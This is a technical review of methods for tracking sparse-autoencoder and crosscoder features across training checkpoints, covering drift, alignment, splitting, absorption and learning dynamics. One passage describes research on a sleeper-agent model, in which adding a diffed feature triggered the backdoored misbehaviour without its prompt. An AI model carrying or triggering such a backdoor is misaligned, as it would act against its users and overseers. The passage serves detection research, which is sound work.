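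SAEs can also share an initialization by accident. According to Paulo and Belrose, all the SAEs in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same random seed, which probably helped a study that matched features between neighbouring layers.

In a warm-started series, each SAE is initialized from the previous one by design, so its directions can lag behind the model's if the training budget is short. For example, if a feature's direction in the model turns by 60 degrees between two checkpoints and then stops, and each refit closes 60% of the remaining angle, the SAE is still 24 degrees behind after one refit, 10 after two and 4 after three. With checkpoints 5,000 steps apart, an abrupt turn would look like a movement lasting more than 10,000 steps. The feature's top-activating examples might look right well before the direction had caught up, so a lag could contribute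 to the main drift result of Xu and colleagues, that directions keep moving after meanings settle.

The reverse-tracking test refits the final SAE backwards through the earlier checkpoints. Both the formation curves and the similarity to the final directions showed the same overall pattern as in the forward series, so early features using up the dictionary can't explain that pattern.

The test also limits how large the lag can be. Lag makes every turn appear too late in the forward series and too early in the reverse series, which still carries the later direction when it reaches an earlier checkpoint. If the forward and reverse curves agree closely, the lag must be small. Xu and colleagues compare the general shape of the curves, not the dates of individual turns, so their results are stronger evidence against a large lag than against a lag of a few checkpoints.

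Reverse tracking can't rule out noise from refitting. If each refit moves a decoder vector in a random direction, with a cosine of 0.99 to its previous position, then 55 refits reduce the cosine to 0.58 even if the model never changes. This noise accumulates with the number of refits between two SAEs, so it would reduce similarity equally in the forward and reverse series. To measure it directly, one could run a null refit, which continues training the SAE on the same checkpoint with fresh text and the usual token budget, and record how far the decoder vectors move.

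### A rotation of the whole space

Rotating all the activations together also lowers the cosine similarity between every feature and its earlier version. Bricken and colleagues list this as a weakness of their method in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*.

Orthogonal Procrustes alignment estimates such a common rotation. Let the rows of *A* be a layer's activations on a set of tokens at the earlier checkpoint, after subtracting their mean, and let *B* hold the activations on the same tokens at the later one. The method finds the rotation, or reflection, that brings *A* as close as possible to *B*:

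$$Q^* = \arg\min_{Q^\top Q = I} \lVert AQ - B \rVert_F^2$$

The subscript *F* means that the squares of all entries are added up. When we expand the square, only the term $-2\,\mathrm{tr}(Q^\top A^\top B)$ depends on *Q*, so we need to make this trace as large as possible. Write the singular value decomposition of $A^\top B$ as $U \Sigma V^\top$. The trace then equals $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma Z)$ with $Z = V^\top Q^\top U$. *Z* is orthogonal, so none of its entries exceeds 1, and the trace is largest when *Z* is the identity matrix. This gives

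$$Q^* = U V^\top$$

The cosine between $d_s Q^*$ and $d_t$ measures what remains of a feature's drift after removing the common rotation.

In a two-dimensional example, ten feature directions are spread evenly around a circle. Between two checkpoints, nine of them turn by 40 degrees and the tenth turns by 80. Fitting the alignment to the ten directions themselves gives a common rotation of 43.8 degrees.

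| | Turn | Cosine before alignment | Remaining angle | Cosine after alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine features | 40° | 0.77 | 3.8° | 1.00 |
| Tenth feature | 80° | 0.17 | 36.2° | 0.81 |

Before alignment, all ten features seem to have drifted considerably, but afterwards only one does. That feature turned an extra 40 degrees, but only 36 remain after alignment because including it in the fit skewed the estimated rotation towards it. Fitting the rotation to the other nine features gives the full 40.

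This pull can be much stronger in high-dimensional spaces. In 768 dimensions, a rotation has almost 300,000 free parameters, enough to turn any set of 768 perpendicular directions exactly onto any other such set, whether or not the two are related. The rotation should therefore be fitted on different features from those it is used to judge, and the fit needs many more tokens than dimensions.

Alignment can also remove a real match between a readout and the hidden states. He and colleagues tested Pythia-1B's hidden states from step 1,000 on a full set of prompts like "The keys to the cabinet". The readout from that step scored the correct verb higher 80% of the time, and the final readout did so 92.5% of the time. After they rotated the final readout to match the early one as closely as possible, its accuracy fell to 56.6%, close to the chance level of 50%. The rotation suited the vocabulary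 as a whole but moved the final readout away from a direction that already encoded singular and plural in the early hidden states. Reporting the cosines both with and without alignment would reveal such cases.

Readout rows can change direction without changing the model's output, because the final normalisation multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain before the readout. He et al. note that doubling a coordinate's gain and halving that coordinate in every readout row leaves all logits unchanged, provided the normalisation's constant offset is also adjusted. In two dimensions, multiplying the second coordinate by three turns the direction (1, 1) into (1, 3), a change of 27 degrees that has no effect on the output if the gain and offset are adjusted to compensate. Procrustes alignment can't undo this rescaling because it only rotates and reflects. Comparing rows after multiplying each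 coordinate by its gain removes the ambiguity.

### Collapse, scaling and the choice of checkpoints

Early checkpoints create a further problem when all activations share a large common component. If this component makes up a share *m* of their squared length, and the remaining parts have a cosine of *c*, the full activations have a cosine of

$$m + (1 - m)\,c$$

With *m* = 0.98, unrelated activations have a cosine of 0.98, and closely related ones, with *c* = 0.8, have a cosine of 0.996. Something similar happened during the early collapse in the small Stanford GPT-2, the only model Xu and colleagues tested that collapsed severely. They recommend relying on the checkpoints after the collapse. Plotting the average cosine between random activations at every checkpoint takes little compute and can detect such a collapse.

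Milder versions persist in fully trained models. Brzozowski and Chung grouped activations from layer 6 of Pythia-160M into clusters and found an average cosine similarity of 0.362 between the cluster centres, which fell to 0.002 after they subtracted the mean activation. Concept axes computed by averaging raw activations would include the same kind of shared component.

Scaling every checkpoint's activations to the same average length affects measures of strength more than measures of direction. Suppose a feature always adds a vector of length 1, while a perpendicular position signal like GPT-2's shrinks from length 3 early in training to 0.5 later. The total length falls from 3.16 to 1.12, so the feature's scaled norm rises almost threefold, from 0.32 to 0.89, even though the feature hasn't changed. Using one positive scale factor per checkpoint doesn't change cosines, but it can push a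 feature across the norm threshold at which researchers begin to count its direction. Publishing the scale factors would let readers undo the scaling.

The choice of checkpoints can change the features themselves. The clearest case is the readout dictionary for Pythia-1B, which lost nearly all its early-decaying features when He and colleagues began the fit at step 256. The spacing of the checkpoints may explain this. Nine of the main dictionary's 32 checkpoints come from steps 0 to 128, when the learning rate is still below a tenth of its maximum and the weights have barely changed from their random starting values. The random readout therefore counts about nine times in the reconstruction error, so including features that describe it lowers the error more. Those features fade as training overwrites the starting weights, so including them would do little to lower the error of a dictionary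 that begins at step 256.

The date of the change is much better supported than the proportions of features that fade, persist or emerge. He et al. fitted 21 dictionaries to Pythia readouts with different widths, sparsity settings and random starts. The fastest change fell between steps 512 and 1,600 in 20 of them, and in the neighbouring interval in the other. The main directions of the readout, measured without any dictionary, also made their largest move shortly before that change.

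The distance between checkpoints also affects how well a crosscoder reconstructs activations. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) fitted crosscoders to pairs and triplets of checkpoints with three random seeds. Replacing the model's activations with the reconstructions usually raised its loss by less than 0.2 nats. For checkpoints far apart in training, the increase was about 0.35 nats and more features were never active. Such a crosscoder may therefore miss some features or describe them less accurately, so one should check the reconstruction at each checkpoint before interpreting a direction there.

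### Good reconstruction without the right directions

All these controls compare dictionaries with each other, but dictionaries can agree and still be wrong about the model's features. Detecting such errors requires artificial data, where the true directions are known.

Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, generated data from 256 random directions in 64 dimensions, with an average of up to eight active at a time. In some settings, certain directions could be active only together with a partner. Plascencia trained 200 ReLU SAEs with 256 or 512 features in ten settings, from 20 random starts each. An SAE counted as recovering the true dictionary if every true direction had its own decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95.

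None of the 200 SAEs fully recovered the true features. The reconstruction error was at most about a thousandth of the signal, yet a typical true direction had a best match of only 0.47 to 0.73, depending on the setting. Across all the SAEs, only 0.4% of the true features met the 0.95 criterion. Doubling the training budget in the setting with the best alignment raised the typical match only from 0.727 to 0.729. A further 3,300 SAEs trained with ordinary small batches also produced no full recovery, although a third of them had only 128 features and couldn't have succeeded.

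If real SAEs behaved like this, a decoder direction could be more than 50 degrees from the feature it represents, and much of the measured drift could come from changes in that error. But the SAEs in this experiment had an unusually large share of their features active on each input, between 23% and 48%. That is 10 to 28 times the true share, whereas the GPT-2 SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues activated 0.4%. In their own test on artificial data, which used fewer features and a TopK SAE, recovery was almost perfect outside the shared plane. The experiment therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that low reconstruction error doesn't establish that the directions are right.

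### A controlled comparison and a minimum protocol

*Stage-Wise Model Diffing* is the best existing template for a drift experiment because it changes one thing at a time. Bricken and colleagues refitted the same 256,000-feature dictionary on four combinations of model and text.

| | Ordinary text | Text with sleeper-agent examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model** | Starting dictionary | Only the text changes |
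| **Sleeper agent** | Only the model changes | Both change |

They reached the last combination by two routes, changing the text first or the model first, and measured how much each feature rotated in the second step of each route. A feature that rotates only because of the text does so in the second step of only the model-first route, so it fails the requirement to rotate in the second step of both.

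Adding a feature found in the sleeper agent to the model's activations triggered the trained misbehaviour without the usual prompt. The false positives from the control, which used an ordinary model, never triggered it. Some features rotated in several unrelated experiments that started from the same dictionary, which suggests that they were prone to rotate regardless of what the model did.

The equivalent for pretraining has two branches. From the SAE for one checkpoint, one branch continues on the same checkpoint and the other moves to the next, with the same text and number of tokens. Only rotation in the second branch beyond that in the first counts as evidence about the model. A minimum protocol for claiming that a feature drifted would combine this with the other controls:

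1. Show that the feature exists at both checkpoints, using its firing pattern or a probe, and that the activations haven't collapsed at either.
2. Measure the seed baseline at each checkpoint separately, with at least two random starts, and report the distribution of cosines as well as the average.
3. For warm-started SAEs, run a null refit for every interval and track in both directions, comparing the dates at which individual features turn.
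4. Subtract the mean activation, publish any scale factors, and give cosines both before and after a Procrustes alignment fitted to other features or to separate tokens.
5. Repeat the fit with a different selection of checkpoints, including one that leaves out the steps nearest initialization.
6. Run the whole procedure on artificial data in which known directions turn by known angles, at a realistic level of sparsity.

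A feature has drifted relative to the others if its aligned cosine between checkpoints is clearly below both the seed baseline and the null refit. If only the unaligned cosine is low, that is evidence that the space rotated.

The study that most needs null refits could add them with modest extra training. In the SAE-Track example on Pythia-410M-deduped, one null refit per interval would take about 0.8 billion tokens of SAE training, less than the 1.1 billion that Xu and colleagues used for the original series.

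## Features that split, merge or change meaning between checkpoints

The measures of drift so far compare a feature with a single counterpart at another checkpoint, but a feature may have several counterparts or none. Features can split or merge, a narrow feature can take over some of a broad feature's tokens, and a feature can start responding to different words. Any of these can reflect a change in the model, but most can also happen when only the dictionary changes.

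### Splitting

In feature splitting, several dictionary features represent one concept. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a clear case in a public SAE with about 16,000 features for layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B. One feature responds to tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another to tokens starting with an uppercase "L". To detect splits, they trained classifiers to recognise a token's first letter from a few SAE features. They counted a split when adding one more feature raised the classifier's F1 score by more than 0.03. They found more splits in sparser SAEs.

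This split came from the dictionary, because the model's weights were fixed. The same thing can happen between checkpoints. An SAE for step 1,000 might have one "L" feature and an SAE for step 2,000 might have separate uppercase and lowercase features, even though the model distinguished the two cases at both steps. If a linear probe separates uppercase from lowercase tokens equally well at both checkpoints, the model didn't start making the distinction in between.

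Dictionary size also affects splitting. In Plascencia's artificial data, which always contained 256 true features, splitting appeared only with a 512-feature dictionary, in 5 of 20 runs.

### How matching records a split

Suppose one feature covers *n* equally common concepts whose directions $c_1, \dots, c_n$ are perpendicular and have length 1. The parent feature points along their average, scaled to length 1. At the next checkpoint, each concept has its own feature. The cosine between the parent and any child is then

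$$d \cdot c_i = \Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} c_j\Big) \cdot c_i = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}$$

The firing patterns give almost the same number. If the parent is active on a share *p* of tokens, always equally strongly, and each child on *p*/*n*, the correlation between parent and child is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{n-p}}$$

which is close to $1/\sqrt n$ when the feature is rare. The table uses *p* = 1%.

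| Children | Cosine | Correlation | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.707 | 0.705 | Kept | Kept |
| 3 | 0.577 | 0.575 | Lost | Kept |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.498 | Lost | Kept by cosine, narrowly lost by correlation |
| 5 | 0.447 | 0.445 | Lost | Lost |

Stecher and colleagues require a correlation of 0.5 to match features, while *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) follows Paulo and Belrose in using a cosine of 0.7 to compare SAEs from different random starts. One of its measures counts every feature whose best cosine exceeds 0.7, so both halves of a two-way split would match the parent. A stricter measure pairs features one to one with the Hungarian algorithm, so the parent can match only one half.

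With one-to-one matching and a correlation threshold of 0.5, a three-way split appears as one surviving feature and two births, while a five-way split appears as one death and five births. Merges reverse these counts, so a three-way merge appears as one surviving feature and two deaths, and a five-way merge as five deaths and one birth.

Features seldom split evenly. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) analyses children that keep the parent's direction and divide its tokens between them. The correlation between each child and the parent, computed without subtracting averages, equals the square root of the child's share of the parent's squared activation. For shares of 70%, 20% and 10%, the correlations are 0.84, 0.45 and 0.32. A correlation threshold of 0.5 would keep only the largest child, even though all three have a cosine of 1 with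 the parent. Children's directions are usually neither identical nor orthogonal. Four children with a cosine of 0.5 to each other have a cosine of 0.79 to their average, so a cosine threshold of 0.7 would keep all four, but a correlation threshold of 0.5 could lose them.

### Merging

Features can merge because the model begins to treat different inputs alike. Xu and colleagues describe a feature in Pythia-410M-deduped that responds to "utilize", "utilized" and "utilizing". Early in training, the activations for such word forms lie in separate clusters that gradually move together. This change is in the model, so one can confirm it without an SAE by measuring the cosines between the clusters' average activations.

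*HiPACE* describes how a merge can occur in the dictionary instead. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, compare the cost of describing a family of concepts, such as kinds of fruit, with one shared feature or with separate ones. Each concept *i* has the vector

$$u_i = v + \alpha r_i$$

where *v* is a direction common to the family, $r_i$ is a direction specific to the concept, and $\alpha$ is the size of the specific part. All these directions are perpendicular and have length 1. Suppose *k* members of the family are active at once, and the dictionary pays $\lambda$ for every active feature. Separate features reconstruct the activation perfectly at a cost of $\lambda k$. A single feature along *v* costs $\lambda$ but misses the specific parts, which adds an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The shared feature is cheaper when

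$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

For *k* = 2 and $\lambda$ = 0.5, the boundary is at $\alpha$ = 0.5. If the concepts gradually become more distinct in the model, so that $\alpha$ is 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 at four checkpoints, the optimal dictionary has one shared feature at the first two and separate features at the last two. The feature appears to split suddenly even though the model changed gradually. A gradual loss of distinctness would likewise look like a sudden merge.

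The formula compares only these two options, and it favours a shared feature only for concepts that are active together. With *k* = 1, it always favours separate features. On artificial data, Zhang and colleagues found that trained SAEs switched between the options about where the formula predicts in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, the dictionaries kept a shared feature alongside specific ones. In public SAEs for Pythia-160M, the ranking of unseen word families roughly matched the prediction, with a correlation of −0.61 in layer 6 and −0.91 in layer 11. These results support the predicted order but don't show where the switch happens, and none of the tests followed a model through training. Plascencia saw no merging, even when every feature was nested with another and theory predicted that merging must occur.

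One feature replacing another can also look like a merge. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit and colleagues fitted a crosscoder to the middle layer of Pythia-1B at three checkpoints, taken after about 1 billion training tokens, after about 4 billion and at the end of training. They report how each feature's effect on subject–verb agreement was divided among the checkpoints. A feature for the word piece "-ans", as in "vans", had shares of 53%, 33% and 15%. A feature for plural nouns that refer to people, such as "students", had 2%, 68% and 30%. This order fits the paper's conclusion that word-piece detectors give way to more abstract features, but the shares don't show that one feature developed into the other. A feature for "man" had shares of 52%, 1% and 46%. Tracking features by this effect would show it disappearing and returning, although the crosscoder treats it as one feature throughout.

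### Absorption

In feature absorption, a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some of the inputs the general feature would be expected to cover. Chanin and colleagues studied an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B in which feature 6510 responds to tokens that start with "S". On the token "short", feature 6510 is inactive, and feature 1085, which responds to variants of that word, is active instead. The decoder direction of feature 1085 has a cosine of 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction found by a linear probe, about a fifth of the value for feature 6510. But feature 1085 is about five times as active on "short" as feature 6510 is on the tokens it responds to, so it adds a similar amount along the probe direction. Removing feature 1085 strongly reduced the model's preference for "S" as the first letter, but removing everything except its component along the probe direction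 had no significant effect.

Absorption lowers the activity penalty without making the reconstruction worse. Let *s* and *t* be perpendicular unit directions for "starts with S" and "short", and let the activation vector on the word "short" be *s* + *t*. Two separate features, each with an activation of 1, have a total penalty of 2. A single feature with direction $(s+t)/\sqrt2$ and an activation of $\sqrt2$ gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of 1.41. The general "starts with S" feature works as before on all other words that start with S.

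Chanin and colleagues demonstrated feature absorption in a toy experiment with four features in 50 dimensions. When the features were active independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature could be active only together with another, the SAE absorbed the broader feature into the latent for the narrower one. The true feature directions were the same in both runs, so the difference came from the dictionary.

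When absorption begins between checkpoints, the two features change differently. In the example with *s* and *t*, the "short" feature keeps its firing pattern, but its direction turns 45 degrees, from *t* to $(s+t)/\sqrt2$. A drift study would record a large rotation even if the model's direction for "short" had not moved. The "starts with S" feature keeps its direction but stops firing on some tokens. At the toy experiment's frequencies, 25% for the general feature and 5% for the specific one, its old and new firing patterns would correlate at 0.87, so matching would miss the change. In Gemma, a cosine of 0.12 corresponds to a turn of about 7 degrees, so absorbing one general feature may often contribute little to measured drift.

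A real change in the model can still trigger absorption. If "starts with S" forms at step 5,000, the older "short" feature can absorb it, and the direction of "short" then changes because a different feature has appeared. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more often in wider and sparser ones. An SAE series with a fixed sparsity penalty may become sparser or denser as the model trains, so the amount of absorption could also change between checkpoints.

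### Changes of meaning under a fixed index

Warm-started SAEs keep each feature at the same index, so researchers can read the examples that activate it most strongly at every checkpoint. Xu and colleagues did this for 256 randomly chosen features of Pythia-410M-deduped and found three patterns.

- **Maintaining:** the feature responds to the same token throughout.
- **Shifting:** the feature moves from one token to another, or from a token to a broader concept.
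- **Grouping:** the feature's examples look like noise at first and later share a token or a concept.

Grouping is the pattern closest to formation. The model itself probably changed in these cases, because the separate comparison of activations also shows examples of the same concept becoming more similar. Shifting is harder to interpret, because the model may have stopped representing the old meaning, or it may still represent it while the SAE uses that index for something else.

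The word "firm" illustrates a narrower change. At step 0, the strongest examples of one feature include both the adjective, as in "absolutely firm", and the noun for a company, as in "landscape design firm". Both senses remain between steps 5,000 and 11,000, when one example is about a firm mattress. By the end of training, all six published examples refer to companies. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the model learning to distinguish the two senses, which is plausible because the random network's activations depend on little besides the token itself. But a few top examples don't show what happened to the adjective. It may still activate the feature weakly, or it may now have its own feature, in which case the original has split. Tracking each index separately can't reveal a split, because the other half would appear as an unrelated feature that shifted or grouped.

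Xu and colleagues consider it impossible to follow every initial feature to the end of training, partly because of the merging activations, wide checkpoint gaps and incomplete dictionaries discussed earlier. Shifting is another reason. At step 0 the SAE finds mostly token-level features, and once training has produced broader ones, some of the old indices come to represent those instead.

### Temporal splitting in crosscoders

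A crosscoder can split a concept into different features for different stages of training. Ge and colleagues found this in their 98,304-feature crosscoder on layer 6 of Pythia-160M. Features 66688, 53542 and 42307 all respond to long sequences that contain repeated text and help the model continue such repetitions. Each feature appears sharply, exists for one continuous period and disappears sharply, and the three periods don't overlap.

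To test whether dictionary size was responsible, Ge and colleagues searched crosscoders with 6,144 to 98,304 features for decoder vectors that had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with this concept's direction at any checkpoint. Every checkpoint after step 2,000 had almost exactly one such feature, regardless of dictionary size, but larger dictionaries had more distinct matching features in total across checkpoints. The concept was therefore present continuously, and larger dictionaries represented it with more features in succession.

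The hypothetical decoder norms below show how this can mislead.

| Step | 2,000 | 10,000 | 34,000 | 61,000 | 88,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature B | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Largest norm | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The table shows two abrupt appearances and two abrupt disappearances of individual features, but the largest norm, which better measures the concept's strength here, hardly changes. Researchers measuring how steeply features emerge would count B and C as forming suddenly and late, although nothing new formed when they appeared.

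The sharp boundaries probably arise because the crosscoder shares one code across checkpoints, which fits a slowly changing firing pattern poorly. With spare capacity, it can reduce the error by using one code for early checkpoints and another for later ones. Keeping both active at the same checkpoint would add to the sparsity penalty, so the penalty favours a quick switch between them. Ge and colleagues also suspect that slightly different firing patterns are the cause. If they are right, the model changed gradually and the crosscoder represented that change as abrupt steps.

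They describe temporal splitting as rare and mostly limited to features that are active on many tokens. Their lifetime measurements support this. Most emergent features are present at more than 60% of checkpoints, and at most one of several features with non-overlapping periods can last that long. Temporal splitting therefore can't account for most emergent features, but it could account for a large share of the short-lived ones, including those that seem to appear abruptly late in training.

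One feature can also replace another because the model has improved. In sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", Ge and colleagues found three features that each contributed most to the correct verb at different points in training. Two of them, 50159 and 69636, mark the end of the phrase between subject and verb, and 69636 does so more accurately. This difference suggests that the model may have replaced one feature with a better one, though a single feature that improved gradually would look similar if the crosscoder split it in two.

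### The containment index

Stecher and colleagues use nested firing patterns to relate broad features to narrow ones. If $T_u$ is the set of tokens on which feature *u* is active, the containment index is

$$\mathrm{CI}(u,v) = \frac{|T_u \cap T_v|}{|T_u|}$$

the share of *u*'s tokens on which *v* is also active. Suppose a feature for months is active on 100 tokens, a feature for dates on 1,000, and both on 90. The index is 0.90 from months to dates and 0.09 from dates to months. This asymmetry identifies dates as the broader feature, which a correlation can't do.

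Stecher and colleagues use these overlaps to build a graph of features in different layers at the same checkpoint, with edges from broader to narrower features. They also use "containment index" for a feature's number of descendants in this graph. A feature with at least 10 descendants is a root, one with none is a leaf, and the rest are in between. In Pythia-160M, the share of active features that can be reached from a long-lived carrier rises from 31% at step 1,000 to 64% at the end of training. They conclude that the carriers recruit later features as more specific versions of themselves.

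Containment alone doesn't show that a narrow feature descends from a broad one. The narrow feature may have formed independently and happen to be active where the broad one is, or a later SAE may have split it off with no change in the model. Chains of edges are even weaker evidence of descent. If 60% of *C*'s tokens lie within *B* and 60% of *B*'s lie within *A*, *C* and *A* may share no tokens, yet *C* still counts as reachable from *A*.

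Broad features also contain others by chance. A feature active on half of all tokens will cover about half of any unrelated feature's tokens. To exclude such pairs, Stecher and colleagues require the overlap to exceed a chance level, but the printed formula divides the overlap by the frequencies of both features, when it should divide by the broader feature's frequency alone. An unrelated narrow feature active on 1% of tokens would then score 100, when the threshold is 2. Other filters, including repeated resampling of the text, remove some chance edges. In the published example, a layer-8 feature for sentence openers such as "However" and "If" has 243 descendants. Those shown include features for slash-separated modifiers and past-tense verbs. Only three of the broader descendants shown are real specialisations.

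Stecher and colleagues also argue that absorption doesn't explain their graph, because for 99.6% of the 916 edges among carriers, the two features share fewer than four of their eight strongest tokens. But eight tokens are a small sample of a broad feature, so "starts with S" and "short" could easily have no top tokens in common. More importantly, absorption removes the overlap that the index measures. Because feature 6510 is inactive on "short", it has no containment link to feature 1085 on that word, however closely the concepts are related.

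### Lineage graphs, groups and dictionary size

A lineage graph records several parents and children for each feature, which one-to-one matching does not allow. Computing overlap in both directions between neighbouring checkpoints can reveal splits, where several narrow features lie within one earlier feature, and merges, where several earlier features lie within one later feature. The containment index would suit this purpose, although Stecher and colleagues apply it within checkpoints and use one-to-one matching between them.

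Suvorikova and colleagues provide a more complete method based on optimal transport. Each feature has a mass $a_j$, its share of the dictionary's total squared activation. The method distributes this mass over the features of the other dictionary, giving most of it to those with similar firing patterns. Feature *j* sends an amount $P_{jk}$ to feature *k*, so the edge between them has weight $P_{jk}/a_j$, the fraction of *j* assigned to *k*. The 70–20–10 split would give edges of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. In their model of absorption, if the specific feature absorbs 20% of the general feature's squared activation, it receives 20% of the general feature's mass.

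In one comparison, two SAEs for a small model trained on children's stories each had a feature whose top tokens were "mom", "dad" and "my". The method assigned 98.75% of the first feature to the second, but this covered only 54.76% of the second feature's mass. One-to-one matching would have paired the two features and hidden the difference in breadth.

The formulas for splits and absorption hold exactly only for an isolated family of features. In a full dictionary, each feature's matches depend on the other features, and all mass must be matched, so even a new feature would be assigned ancestors. A lineage graph should therefore discard edges between features with dissimilar firing patterns and count the mass on those edges as births or deaths. Weak features need particular care because newly formed features are likely to be weak. In dictionaries of 3,072 and 6,144 features, the weakest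 features, which together made up the last 10% of the squared activation, accounted for 28–40% of the measured disagreement between random starts. Suvorikova and colleagues tested the method across random starts and text topics in four models, but not across checkpoints.

Tracking the subspace that a group of features spans avoids some of these decisions. In the equal four-way split, each child has a squared cosine of 1/4 with the parent, and the four values add up to 1. The parent's direction therefore lies within the children's subspace, and a subspace comparison shows no change. The groups have to stay small because a large subspace contains much of any direction by chance. In 768 dimensions, a four-dimensional subspace contains on average 0.5% of a random direction's squared length, but a 400-dimensional one contains 52%. Gerasimov and colleagues showed that such subspaces can be reproducible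 when single features aren't, but they compared random starts, not checkpoints.

The only remedy researchers have applied to splits across checkpoints is to repeat the analysis at several dictionary sizes, which Ge and colleagues did for the repeated-text features. A study by He and colleagues also varied the size of its readout dictionaries, but to date the overall change rather than to trace individual features. If a feature appears to form at the same point in training as the dictionary grows, the event is more likely to come from the model than from the dictionary. If larger dictionaries add more formation events for the same concept, as they did for repeated text, researchers should combine the split features before measuring how abruptly the concept formed.

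## Why gradient descent can form a feature abruptly

Some features appear abruptly because of the dictionary, but others may do so because of the model, even though each training step changes its weights only slightly. A feature that grows in proportion to its current size stays tiny for a long time and then grows quickly. A gradual change inside the network can also have no visible effect until it crosses a threshold. Researchers have worked out both mechanisms in detail, but in networks much simpler than Pythia.

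### Growth in proportion to size

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) gives exact solutions for how a linear network with one hidden layer learns. The network multiplies its input by two weight matrices and applies no ReLU or similar function. The training data link patterns in the input to patterns in the output. Each link is called a mode, and its strength *s* is a singular value of the input-output correlation matrix.

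The solution assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, and that the starting weights keep the modes from interfering with each other. Each mode then depends on only two numbers, a weight $w_1$ into the hidden layer and a weight $w_2$ out of it. Their product $a = w_1 w_2$ is the strength of the mode in the network. Gradient descent on the squared error gives

$$\tau \frac{dw_1}{dt} = w_2\,(s - a), \qquad \tau \frac{dw_2}{dt} = w_1\,(s - a)$$

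where $\tau$ is 1 divided by the learning rate and *t* counts passes through the training examples. Each weight changes in proportion to the other, so when both are near zero, both hardly move, even though the error is at its largest. If the two weights start out equal, they stay equal, and the equations combine into $\tau\, da/dt = 2a(s-a)$. The solution is an S-shaped curve that starts at $a_0$:

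$$a(t) = \frac{s}{1 + (s/a_0 - 1)\,e^{-2st/\tau}}$$

The mode reaches half its final strength when the second term in the denominator equals 1, which gives

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s} \ln\!\Big(\frac{s}{a_0} - 1\Big) \approx \frac{\tau}{2s} \ln \frac{s}{a_0}$$

It reaches 10% when that term equals 9 and 90% when it equals 1/9. The rise from 10% to 90% therefore takes $(\tau/2s)\ln 81$, or about $2.2\,\tau/s$. The starting value $a_0$ affects when the rise begins but not how long it takes. The table gives times in units of $\tau/s$.

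| $s/a_0$ | 10% | 50% | 90% | Length of rise | Rise as share of half-way time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.35 | 3.45 | 4.55 | 2.20 | 64% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.81 | 6.91 | 8.01 | 2.20 | 32% |

Starting a thousand times smaller doubles the wait, but the rise itself takes just as long. The rise is therefore steeper on a logarithmic time axis, since the time at 90% is 1.4 times the time at 10%, instead of 1.9 times. A network with a single layer of weights has no such wait, because its weight follows $\tau\, dw/dt = s - w$ and moves fastest at the beginning.

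Stronger modes rise earlier, and a smaller starting value separates the rises more. Suppose two modes have strengths 1 and 0.5. If both start at 0.001, the second passes 10% of its final strength before the first reaches 90% of its own. If both start at 0.000001, the first reaches 90% at 8.0$\tau$ and the second doesn't pass 10% until 10.9$\tau$. Between those times little changes and the loss is nearly flat, because the network is close to a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero although the loss can still fall in some direction. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) derives this saddle-to-saddle pattern. It shows that the time spent waiting near a saddle grows as the logarithm of 1 over the starting scale, while the time taken to move to the next saddle doesn't depend on that scale.

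In that analysis, the modes' directions converge before their strengths grow. Features in Pythia, however, keep changing direction long after they have become strong. The linear theory can therefore explain an abrupt rise in strength but not the later drift.

Saxe and colleagues' formula has held up somewhat beyond its assumptions. In their simulations, a linear network that started from small random weights and a network with a nonlinear tanh function both followed the predicted curves reasonably well, although Saxe and colleagues warned that the nonlinear match probably depends on the task. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the noise from training on small batches doesn't fundamentally change the saddle-to-saddle pattern. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) extends the idea to several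 kinds of two-layer network, where each drop in the loss corresponds to a newly learned feature.

There is much less evidence for the pattern in deeper networks. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists establishing the pattern throughout their training as an open problem. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) describes the pattern as most applicable to early learning and simple settings.

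Pythia's training also differs in its learning-rate warmup and its optimiser, Adam, both of which affect the wait. The warmup delays any early growth and makes it steeper. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size, so a weight with a tiny gradient can still move quickly. If every step moved $w_1$ and $w_2$ by the same fixed amount, *a* would grow with the square of time. Starting near zero, it would take three times as long to reach 90% as to reach 10%, and a smaller start would no longer sharpen the rise. In practice, many features share each weight, so their gradients also affect Adam's scaling.

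### Jumps between arrangements in toy models of superposition

In a small space, features also have to make room for each other. Elhage and colleagues measured how much room each feature has by its dimensionality,

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

where $W_i$ is the vector that the toy network assigns to feature *i* and $\hat W_i$ is the same vector scaled to length 1. A feature that shares its direction with no other has a dimensionality of 1. Two opposite features of equal length have 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 each, five in a regular pentagon have 2/5 each, and a feature that the network leaves out has 0.

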